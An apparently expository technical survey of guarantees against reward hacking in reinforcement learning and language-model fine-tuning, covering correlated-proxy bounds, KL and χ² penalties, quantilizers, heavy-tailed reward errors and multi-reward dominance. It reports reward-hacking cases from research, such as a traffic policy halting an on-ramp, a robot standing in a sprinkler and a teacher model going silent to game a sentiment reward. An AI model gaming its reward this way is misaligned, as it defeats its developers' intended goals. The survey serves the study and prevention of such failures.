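Even an unhackable proxy reward can give the wrong dominance result. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by a constant that depends on the prompt is unhackable, but those constants can reverse the result when rewards are pooled across prompts.

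### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues replace unhackability with a weaker requirement. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies and sets a clear threshold for failure. It also covers learned rewards, because if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

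The correlation describes only what the reference does, so the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. To limit this risk, Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far the learned policy moves with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each pair of state and action, take the ratio of how often the two policies visit it. Then χ² is the average of (ratio − 1)² over the reference's visits. It is 1 if the learned policy keeps to a random half of what the reference does, and 4 if it keeps to a random fifth. Their theorem is

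true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where both gains are changes in average reward, in standard deviations under the reference.

To prove this, let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Under the reference, P − rT has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to the learned policy can raise the average of P − rT by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from rT, and dividing by r gives the result.

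Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound guarantees a true gain only when χ² is below 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a sharper bound:

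true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the same example, the second bound guarantees 0.8 with χ² = 1 and about −0.24 with χ² = 4. It falls to zero at the same divergence as the first bound, so it strengthens the guarantee without extending its range. The table applies both bounds to choosing the best of N responses to one prompt, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

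| N | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.25 | None | None |

These are worst cases. If the true reward were also normally distributed and linearly related to the proxy, choosing the best of 32 would give a true gain of about 1.66.

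Neither bound applies if the learned policy does something the reference never does. In the opening example, the reference never produces the responses that score 3, so χ² is infinite. A language model usually gives every text some probability, but χ² can still be very large. If the learned policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference produces one time in a million, χ² is about 250,000.

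### Averages, not quantiles

The theorem concerns average reward. Like safe policy improvement, it therefore allows bad outcomes to become more common while the average rises, even with a perfect proxy.

An implementer could apply the theorem separately at each threshold t, using a reward of 1 when the true reward exceeds t and 0 otherwise. This works poorly for rare harm. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are harmful, and an automatic flag that marks 1% of responses catches 80% of the harmful ones. The correlation between the flag and actual harm is then about 0.8. Even if training removes every flagged response, the proxy gain is only 0.1 standard deviations, because the flag was already rare. The theorem then guarantees a fall in harm only if χ² is below about 0.03, a hundredth of the limit for a gain of one standard deviation, so the learned policy could hardly differ from the reference.

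### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxies in five environments, all with a positive correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference:

- **Traffic:** The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. The trained policy stopped a car on a highway on-ramp, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind waited indefinitely.
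- **Pandemic:** The proxy for choosing lockdown rules omits their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The true reward measures a diabetic patient's health risk, but the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **Language model:** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.

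The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The penalties discourage moving away from the reference policy. The KL penalty compares the policies' action probabilities in each state, while the χ² penalty compares how often they visit each state and take each action there.

| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
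|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the reference's in all five environments, which rules out dominance on the true reward. With the χ² penalty, it rose above the reference's in all five. The KL penalty made almost no difference in the pandemic task and did not help in the glucose task. A small change to each insulin dose can eventually move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, even though the action probabilities in each state stay similar. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in such environments, almost every penalty based only on action probabilities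 fails to guarantee an improvement.

For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, comparing action probabilities and comparing visits are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. KL grows slowly as a response becomes much more likely than it is under the reference, which is a particular weakness when reward errors have heavy tails. In the experiment, the KL and χ² penalties both gave a median win rate slightly above 50% against the reference. But one of the five KL runs had a win rate of only 12%, while the lowest with χ² was 52%.

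Laidlaw and colleagues picked the size of the penalty using the true reward, which a developer relying on a proxy would not have, so these results show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve. In the glucose task, a χ² penalty five times the best size gave −113.3 and one a tenth of the best size gave −127.0, both far worse than the reference policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the best size matched the theorem's recommendation only if the correlation was about 0.98.

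Liu and colleagues also found that the original method did not train one of its neural networks for long enough. The network estimates how much more often the learned policy visits each state and action than the reference does. Because it was undertrained, some policies still visited states and actions that the reference never visited, where the theorem's bound does not apply. Training the network more thoroughly reduced these visits. Their own method, which optimises the sharper bound, had the best worst-case average reward, but they excluded episodes with such visits from the calculation. They also had to choose the correlation by trial, because nobody has a principled way to set it when the true reward is unknown. Developers can estimate it from careful human ratings of the reference's behaviour, but that estimate does not cover behaviour the reference never shows.

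## Dominance compared with staying close to the reference

Dominance restricts how the learned policy's responses score. A limit on KL divergence instead keeps the probabilities of those responses close to the reference's, whatever they score. The two are easy to confuse because the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective also dominates the reference on the reward it was trained to maximise.

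### Why the exact solution dominates

As in the formula behind DPO, the exact solution multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, multiplying these probabilities by 1, e and e² gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives the second row of the table.

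| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Exact solution, β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best of 2 | 25% | 39% | 36% | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Best of 4 | 6% | 35% | 59% | 1.53 | 0.56 |
| Always the top response | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 |

The exact solution dominates the reference because it has a higher chance of a reward of at least 1 (82% compared with 50%) and of a reward of 2 (53% compared with 20%).

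The same is true for any rewards. The new policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β)/Z, which rises with the reward. Responses with rewards below β log Z therefore lose probability, and those above it gain. If a threshold is below this cut-off, every response at or below the threshold loses probability. If it is at or above the cut-off, every response above the threshold gains probability. Either way, the new policy is at least as likely as the reference to exceed the threshold. This argument applies to each prompt separately, so the exact solution satisfies conditional dominance, and pooled dominance follows for any fixed mix of prompts.

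The argument only requires that the ratio never falls as the reward rises, so it also covers choosing the best of N samples. That case has an even shorter proof. The best sample scores at or below t only if all N do, which has probability F(t)^N, and this is never more than F(t). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states the result as dominance at every quantile. Soft best-of-N, analysed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), picks among the N samples at random but favours higher scores. It also dominates the reference, because its ratio never falls as the reward rises.

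*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers give as the KL divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. For N = 4 the formula gives 0.64, while the true value in the example is 0.56. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence there never exceeds 1.61, the value for always giving the top response. The paper also proves that best-of-N beats the reference at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

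### When a dominance test still adds something

If a developer could solve the KL-penalised objective exactly, testing for dominance on the trained reward would add no information. Real training only approximates the solution, and the objective can improve while dominance fails. In the example, a policy that gives the three responses with probabilities 0.51, 0.15 and 0.34 has an average reward of 0.83 and a KL divergence of 0.09. It raises the objective from 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 1.03 for the exact solution, but it gives the worst response slightly more often than the reference does. If a trained model fails to dominate the reference on its own training reward for some prompt, by more than sampling error could explain, training has not found the exact solution.

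Dominance matters more for a second quantity, such as harm. Suppose the response with a reward of 2 is harmful and the other two are not. The reference then gives the harmful response 20% of the time, and the exact solution gives it 53% of the time. Subtracting a penalty of 1 from that response's reward lowers the 53% to 29%, which is still worse than the reference. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 13%. If the developer requires dominance on harm instead, they don't have to guess how large the penalty must be.

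### Neither requirement implies the other

A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response dominates the reference but can be very far from it. Its KL divergence from the reference is the natural logarithm of one over the reference's probability of giving that response. If the reference gives the response one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8, and if it never does, the divergence is infinite.

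A policy can also be very close to the reference without dominating it. Suppose the reference causes a disaster in 0.01% of cases and the new policy causes one in 0.1%, with nothing else changed. The KL divergence is only 0.0014, less than 1/200 of the exact solution's in the example. But disasters are ten times as common, so the new policy fails both first-order and second-order dominance.

### What closeness protects

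Closeness is useful because it doesn't depend on the reward. If the reward model is wrong, dominance on its scores may be worthless, but a policy close to the reference still can't do unusual things very often. Suppose an event has probability ε under the reference and p under the learned policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

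which limits how large p can be. The table gives the highest possible probability for two rare events.

| Limit | Event with probability 1 in 1,000 under the reference | Event with probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL at most 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| KL at most 0.32 | 9% | 3.4% |
| KL at most 0.64 | 15% | 6.3% |
| Best of 4 | 0.4% | 0.0004% |

Rare events therefore stay fairly rare, but a KL divergence of 0.32 allows a one-in-a-million event to happen about once in 30 cases. Best of 4 limits rare events much more tightly, although its KL divergence can be as high as 0.64. A response can be chosen only if it is among the four samples, so no response becomes more than four times as likely. If rewards are bounded, the exact KL-penalised solution also limits the increase, to a factor of at most exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

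Developers often limit the average KL divergence over all prompts, which is weaker still. An average of 0.32 would allow a divergence of 32 on one prompt in 100 if the policy matched the reference on the rest.

Staying close to the reference can also limit how far the average true reward falls. Mroueh shows that if a reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average can change by at most σ√(2 × KL). With a KL divergence of 0.32, the average true reward could fall by at most 0.8σ, however wrong the proxy is.

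### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the reference's probabilities. With q = 0.5 in the three-response example, it gives the response with a reward of 2 in 40% of cases and the one with a reward of 1 in 60%. It dominates the reference on the proxy, and it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference.

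Jessica Taylor proposed the idea. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, announced it in *New paper* (2015) as a safer alternative to maximising, and gave the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the intuition with a heap of apples. If only one apple is rotten, choosing at random is very likely safe, while choosing as selectively as possible might lead to the rotten one.

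*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If the reference causes at most k units of harm that the proxy doesn't measure, on average, then the quantilizer causes at most k/q on average. For example, if the reference averages 0.01 units of unmeasured harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages at most 0.1. Any policy that makes some action 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference has the same worst case, because all the harm might come from that action. Therefore, no policy with the same guarantee can get a higher average proxy reward.

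The quantilizer's guarantee allows harm to become ten times as common when q = 0.1, so it is much weaker than dominance on harm. However, it also covers harms that nobody has measured, whereas dominance needs a harm score. In long tasks, the developer has to apply the cap to whole episodes, because quantilizing each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5 could make a dangerous sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely.

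The guarantee also fails if actions can have large hidden benefits. A very good action might then offset a very bad one, so that the reference looks acceptable on average, but the quantilizer might keep only the bad one. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

Carey's experiments used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. The quantilizers beat an agent trained to maximise the proxy in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The pinball game was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the guarantee did not predict where the method would help.

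*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation in this way reduces performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to accept some of that loss. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With a strong enough KL penalty, optimising even a proxy that contains little information can improve on current performance. The result proves only that such a proxy exists, so a developer's own proxy might not have this property.

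### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can gain an enormous amount of proxy reward with no gain in true reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the result applies when the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of the error exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

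Their theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy has an average proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct one, pick a threshold t, raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the rest. The extreme responses contribute more than c to the average reward, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

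(c/t) × log(1/P)

where P is the reference's chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so its average reward is 1.5. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference's chance of exceeding t | New policy's chance | New average reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
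|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The policy in the last row acts like the reference in all but one case in 100,000. If the reference had a light tail, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same changes would keep the KL divergence close to 10. The χ² divergence, used in the bounds for correlated proxies, would also reveal the problem, because it grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

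Every policy in this table dominates the reference on the proxy, because the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's never falls as the proxy reward rises, so it meets both requirements. But if the extreme scores are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the optimisation doesn't necessarily do damage. It can do damage if harm is heavy-tailed, because the same theorem then allows a large rise in average harm at almost no KL divergence.

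If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They also study systems that select responses by requiring the proxy to exceed a rising threshold, as a quantilizer does when q shrinks. There, they find that independent heavy-tailed errors reduce the benefit to nothing, while sufficiently light-tailed ones let the true reward keep rising.

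Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption. In one example, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores come almost entirely from responses in that range, so even extreme selection can't raise the average true reward above about 1.

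### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The results on written text are more relevant, because no developer would use random tokens as a reference policy.

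The paper also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's outputs averaged 0.33, and the model was extremely unlikely to produce that sequence. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer sequences with more extreme scores.

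These measurements suggest that heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation observed with learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues think the errors more likely depend on the true reward. They also warn that rewards used in future may have heavier tails, as financial returns do. A developer could clip the reward to a fixed range, but a trading agent trained this way would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below that range.

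### Later work on tails and closeness

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's, the proxy and the true reward become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more, selecting for high proxy scores keeps raising the true reward, whatever their correlation. The paper also constructs a case where large heavy-tailed errors tend to occur on responses with low true reward. As the required proxy score m rises, the average true reward falls towards its minimum of zero, in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1). A larger b means a lighter tail, so the true reward falls faster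 when the errors have lighter tails. A developer therefore can't tell how much damage selection will do from the heaviness of the tail alone.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though not for power laws such as the 1/t³ example. This does not guarantee that the true reward rises.

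The experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The proxy scores were raised to powers of up to 10, keeping their signs, to create heavy tails. With a KL penalty, the stand-in reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, which trained a model to find token sequences that fooled a reward model. However, all the penalties had the same weight, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

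### Closeness to an imitation

Even a strict limit on distance from the reference may not help if the reference only imitates the people or system that developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an imitator assigns some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because it has not seen enough data to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those actions. The KL divergence from the learned policy to the demonstrators can be infinite even if the learned policy is close to the imitator and the imitator is a good model of the demonstrators.

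They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 for a conversation of up to 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a budget of 10, it moved partly towards the same behaviour. A language-model judge preferred the original model's conversations in 89% of comparisons with the budget-20 policy and 85% with the budget-10 policy.

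A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to permanently adopt a behaviour that the reference shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total KL divergence over a conversation, not the average per token. In their experiment, most of the divergence came from switching to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little. They propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists for language models.

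### Which requirement to use

Dominance works better for outcomes that developers can score accurately, especially if the reference is poor. It allows large changes in behaviour as long as the results don't get worse, whereas staying close to the reference would preserve many of its faults. Staying close is more useful when the reference is acceptable but developers don't trust the reward or can't list every possible harm. A system that picks the best of a few samples already dominates the reference on the score it uses, so its developers can concentrate on testing for harm. Fine-tuning a language model on a learned reward usually calls for both, as in RAD, which combines a KL penalty with a constraint on harm scores.

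Developers who rely on closeness should base the limit on the rare events they worry about. Suppose the reference does something unacceptable once in 100,000 cases, and they could tolerate it once in 10,000. Best of 10, or a quantilizer with q = 0.1, guarantees a rate no higher than that, even if nobody can recognise the behaviour. A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.00014 to give the same guarantee, which would leave almost no room for training to improve the policy.

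## Requiring dominance under every plausible reward

Developers who don't know which reward is right can require the learned policy to dominate the reference under every reward in a set. If the true reward is in the set, the learned policy then dominates under the true reward too. As with a single proxy, this also holds if the true reward is a non-decreasing function of a reward in the set. But if all the rewards in the set share an error, the learned policy can meet this requirement and still be worse than the reference under the true reward.

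The reference policy always meets this requirement because it dominates itself under every reward, so it remains available as a fallback. But each added reward can rule out policies that would otherwise pass. Suppose a system can answer a question in four ways, and the reference policy picks each a quarter of the time.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 2 | 0 |
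| Short | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rambling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The next table shows the highest average correctness that a policy can reach while dominating the reference under every reward in the set.

| Rewards in the set | Best policy | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Always full | 3 |
| Correctness, clarity | 75% full, 25% short | 2.75 |
| Correctness, clarity, brevity | 25% full, 75% short | 2.25 |
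| The same three and the reverse of correctness | The reference | 1.5 |

The last row adds a reward that prefers wrong answers. A policy that dominates the reference under both a reward and its reverse must have the same reward distribution as the reference, so only the reference passes. A set containing every conceivable reward would have the same effect in any task, so the developer has to leave out implausible ones.

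### Dominance can fail for an average of the rewards

Dominance under two rewards doesn't imply dominance under their average. Suppose each policy below has two equally likely outcomes, written as (reward 1, reward 2).

| | Outcomes | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Always 0.5 |
| New policy | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

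The new policy has the same distribution as the reference under each reward, so it passes both tests. But the sum of the rewards changes from always being 1 to being 0 or 2 with equal probability. This fails second-order dominance too, because the mean is the same and the worst half of cases is worse. The same problem remains if both of the new policy's outcomes are 0.1 higher on each reward. The policy is then strictly better than the reference under each reward, but the sum is still only 0.2 half the time.

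Testing each reward separately doesn't account for how the rewards vary together. Here, the reference always does well on one reward when it does badly on the other, while the new policy fails on both at once. Average returns don't have this problem, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A policy that improves the average of every reward therefore also improves the average of any mixture with non-negative weights.

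Testing each reward separately is enough if one of the two rewards is exactly right and the developer doesn't know which. It is also enough if half the users care only about reward 1 and the other half only about reward 2, because each group's distribution is then no worse. It is not enough if the same person cares about both rewards.

One remedy is to add mixtures of the rewards to the set. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the developer can test weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for the first reward, with the remaining weight on the second. Any other mixture differs from one of these eleven by at most 0.05 on every outcome. By the argument for a proxy with bounded error, passing all eleven tests guarantees dominance for every mixture, up to a tolerance of 0.1.

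Testing mixtures requires putting the rewards on a common scale, which testing each reward separately does not. Mixtures also leave out rewards that combine the two in other ways. Suppose the reference is the same as before, and a new policy gives (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 1) with equal probability. The new policy dominates under every weighted average. But someone who needs only one of the two to go well might value an outcome at the higher of its two rewards. Under that reward, the new policy does not dominate, because the reference always gets 1 and the new policy gets 0.5 half the time.

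A joint comparison of the reward vectors also covers these cases. The new policy jointly dominates the reference policy if their outcomes can be paired so that, in every pair, the new policy's outcome is at least as high on every reward. It then dominates under every reward that never falls when a member of the set rises, including the lowest member, the highest member and all the mixtures. Kaya and colleagues' joint comparison is weaker, as the delivery example showed.

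Joint dominance is hard to achieve with many rewards, just as a large group of users rarely agrees on a ranking. A developer could use the joint comparison only for a few rewards that people are likely to need together, and test the others separately.

### Improving every average from logged data

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend baseline bootstrapping to several rewards. For a baseline policy that produced the logs, they require

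Pr[ρₖ(new policy) ≥ ρₖ(baseline) − ζ for every reward k] ≥ 1 − δ

where ρₖ is the average return under reward k. The user also gives each reward a weight, and the method looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum that meets the requirement. If the weights are badly chosen, the policy may improve less than it could have, but the guarantee for each reward still holds.

In every state, the new action probabilities have to meet two conditions:

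- **Limited change where data are scarce:** The method multiplies the change in each action's probability by a bound on the estimation error for that action. The total must be at most ε. Moving 10% of the probability between two actions with error bounds of 0.5 uses up a budget of 0.1.
- **No estimated loss:** In the environment estimated from the logs, the new probabilities must be at least as good as the baseline's on average, separately for each reward.

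The baseline meets both conditions, and linear programming finds the best probabilities in each state. Adding more rewards requires little extra data, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards.

The method guarantees that the loss on each reward is at most εHV, with H and V as in the bound for ordinary baseline bootstrapping. Two policies' returns can differ by at most 2V, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 2/H. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so H was 100 and the limit was 0.02. Satija and colleagues tested three values of ε with fixed settings, and only the smallest, 0.01, was below this limit.

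The first experiments used 100 random ten-by-ten grids, with one reward for reaching a goal quickly and another that penalised time spent in pits. A run failed if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward. Maximising the weighted sum without safeguards often failed, however much data there was. Requiring no estimated loss, but not limiting how much the policy could change, still often failed when data were scarce. With both requirements, the failure rate rose with ε but stayed below the 10% target at every dataset size.

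The second test used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The first reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second reward subtracted 10 for each treatment decision that clinicians had made fewer than ten times in similar patients. The table gives estimated results on held-out patients. It shows the second reward as a penalty, so lower values of it are better.

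| Weights chosen by the user | Method | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Multi-objective bootstrapping | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal | Multi-objective bootstrapping | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Rare treatments only | Weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Rare treatments only | Multi-objective bootstrapping | 76.1 | 0.07 |

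Bootstrapping improved on the clinicians' estimated scores under both rewards, whichever weights the user chose, while the weighted sum did so only with equal weights. A survival score of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients survived, which is more likely an estimation error than a real improvement. The policy with this score recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient states where clinicians usually gave none, compared with 93 for bootstrapping with equal weights.

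The choice of weights still mattered. Bootstrapping with survival-only weights barely raised the survival score, while equal weights raised it by 22 points and cut the penalty. The survival-only run did not find this policy, which was better on both rewards, probably because it used a tighter limit on change.

Satija and colleagues caution that all these scores are estimates and that the policies are not ready for use on patients. The guarantee covers every weighted mixture of the two rewards, with a tolerance that grows with the weights. But like other forms of safe policy improvement, it covers only average outcomes, not the worst ones.

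### Beating demonstrations on every feature

A system that learns from human demonstrations may have no explicit reward. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, assume that each demonstrator cares about a known list of costs, such as time and risk, with unknown non-negative weights. If the learned behaviour is no more costly than a demonstration on every item in the list, its total weighted cost is no higher, whatever the weights. This holds even if every demonstrator has different weights.

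Beating every demonstration on every item is often impossible, so the method minimises how far the behaviour is from doing so. For each cost, the subdominance is

max(α × [learned behaviour's cost − demonstration's cost] + 1, 0)

where α sets how much that cost matters and the 1 adds a margin. Suppose α is 1 for both time and hard braking. A learned drive takes 10 minutes with three hard stops, and the demonstration took 12 minutes with two. The time term is max(−2 + 1, 0), or 0, and the braking term is max(1 + 1, 0), or 2. Training would therefore try to reduce the braking. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat by the margin, so they soon contribute nothing, while good ones keep influencing the result.

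On a task of moving a computer cursor to a target, this method beat 78% of demonstrations on every cost. An established method that infers a reward from the demonstrations beat 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed poor demonstrations from its training data.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses subdominance directly as the training signal for reinforcement learning. It proves that if the subdominance is zero, the demonstrator would find the behaviour acceptable under any positive weighting of the costs, even after each cost is rescaled by an increasing function. In the paper's example, a simulated lunar lander that touches down closer to the pad and rotates less than the demonstration is acceptable to anyone who cares only about those two costs. The lander could still waste any amount of fuel if fuel use is not one of the costs.

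### From single demonstrations to distributions

Comparing behaviour with every demonstration is stricter than requiring stochastic dominance. In their 2025 work on imitation, Farajzadeh and colleagues replaced that comparison with stochastic dominance over the demonstrations' reward distribution, across a range of reward functions. Their method, pluralistic stochastic dominance, uses optimal transport to match policy samples with demonstrations, then trains on the matched pairs.

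To see what matching changes, suppose half the demonstrators drive fast and take risks, with a time cost of 2 and a risk cost of 5. The other half drive slowly and safely, with costs of 6 and 1.

| Learned policy's costs (time, risk) | Averages no worse | Can be matched with demonstrations it equals or beats | Equals or beats every demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 3) | Yes | No | No |
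| (2, 4) or (5, 1), equally often | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always (2, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first policy matches the demonstrators' average costs by always compromising, so someone in a hurry never gets a fast trip. The third may be physically impossible. The second improves on both driving styles. It dominates the demonstrations under every reward that never rises with either cost, because a single matching works for both costs. If each cost needed its own matching, the policy could dominate on each cost separately without dominating jointly.

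Requiring dominance under every plausible reward favours policies that keep several good ways of doing a task. In the group's later Point Bot experiment, the dominance method kept both kinds of route and a range of compromises between them, while training on the weighted true rewards left only one kind. That experiment compared the policy with an initial imitator, so it doesn't show how often the imitation method dominates the demonstrations themselves.

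### What reward-model ensembles can remove

For language models, developers can get a set of rewards by training several reward models, called an ensemble. They usually combine the models' scores into one number, for example by taking the average or the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for differences between the scores.

Requiring dominance under each model is stricter than requiring it for their average. Suppose the reference's responses score 1 on all five models, and a new policy exploits a flaw in one model, so its responses score 10 on that model and 0 on the other four. The average rises from 1 to 2, but dominance fails under four models. If developers train on the lowest score across the models, they should add that score to the set as another reward, because dominance under each model separately doesn't guarantee dominance under the lowest score.

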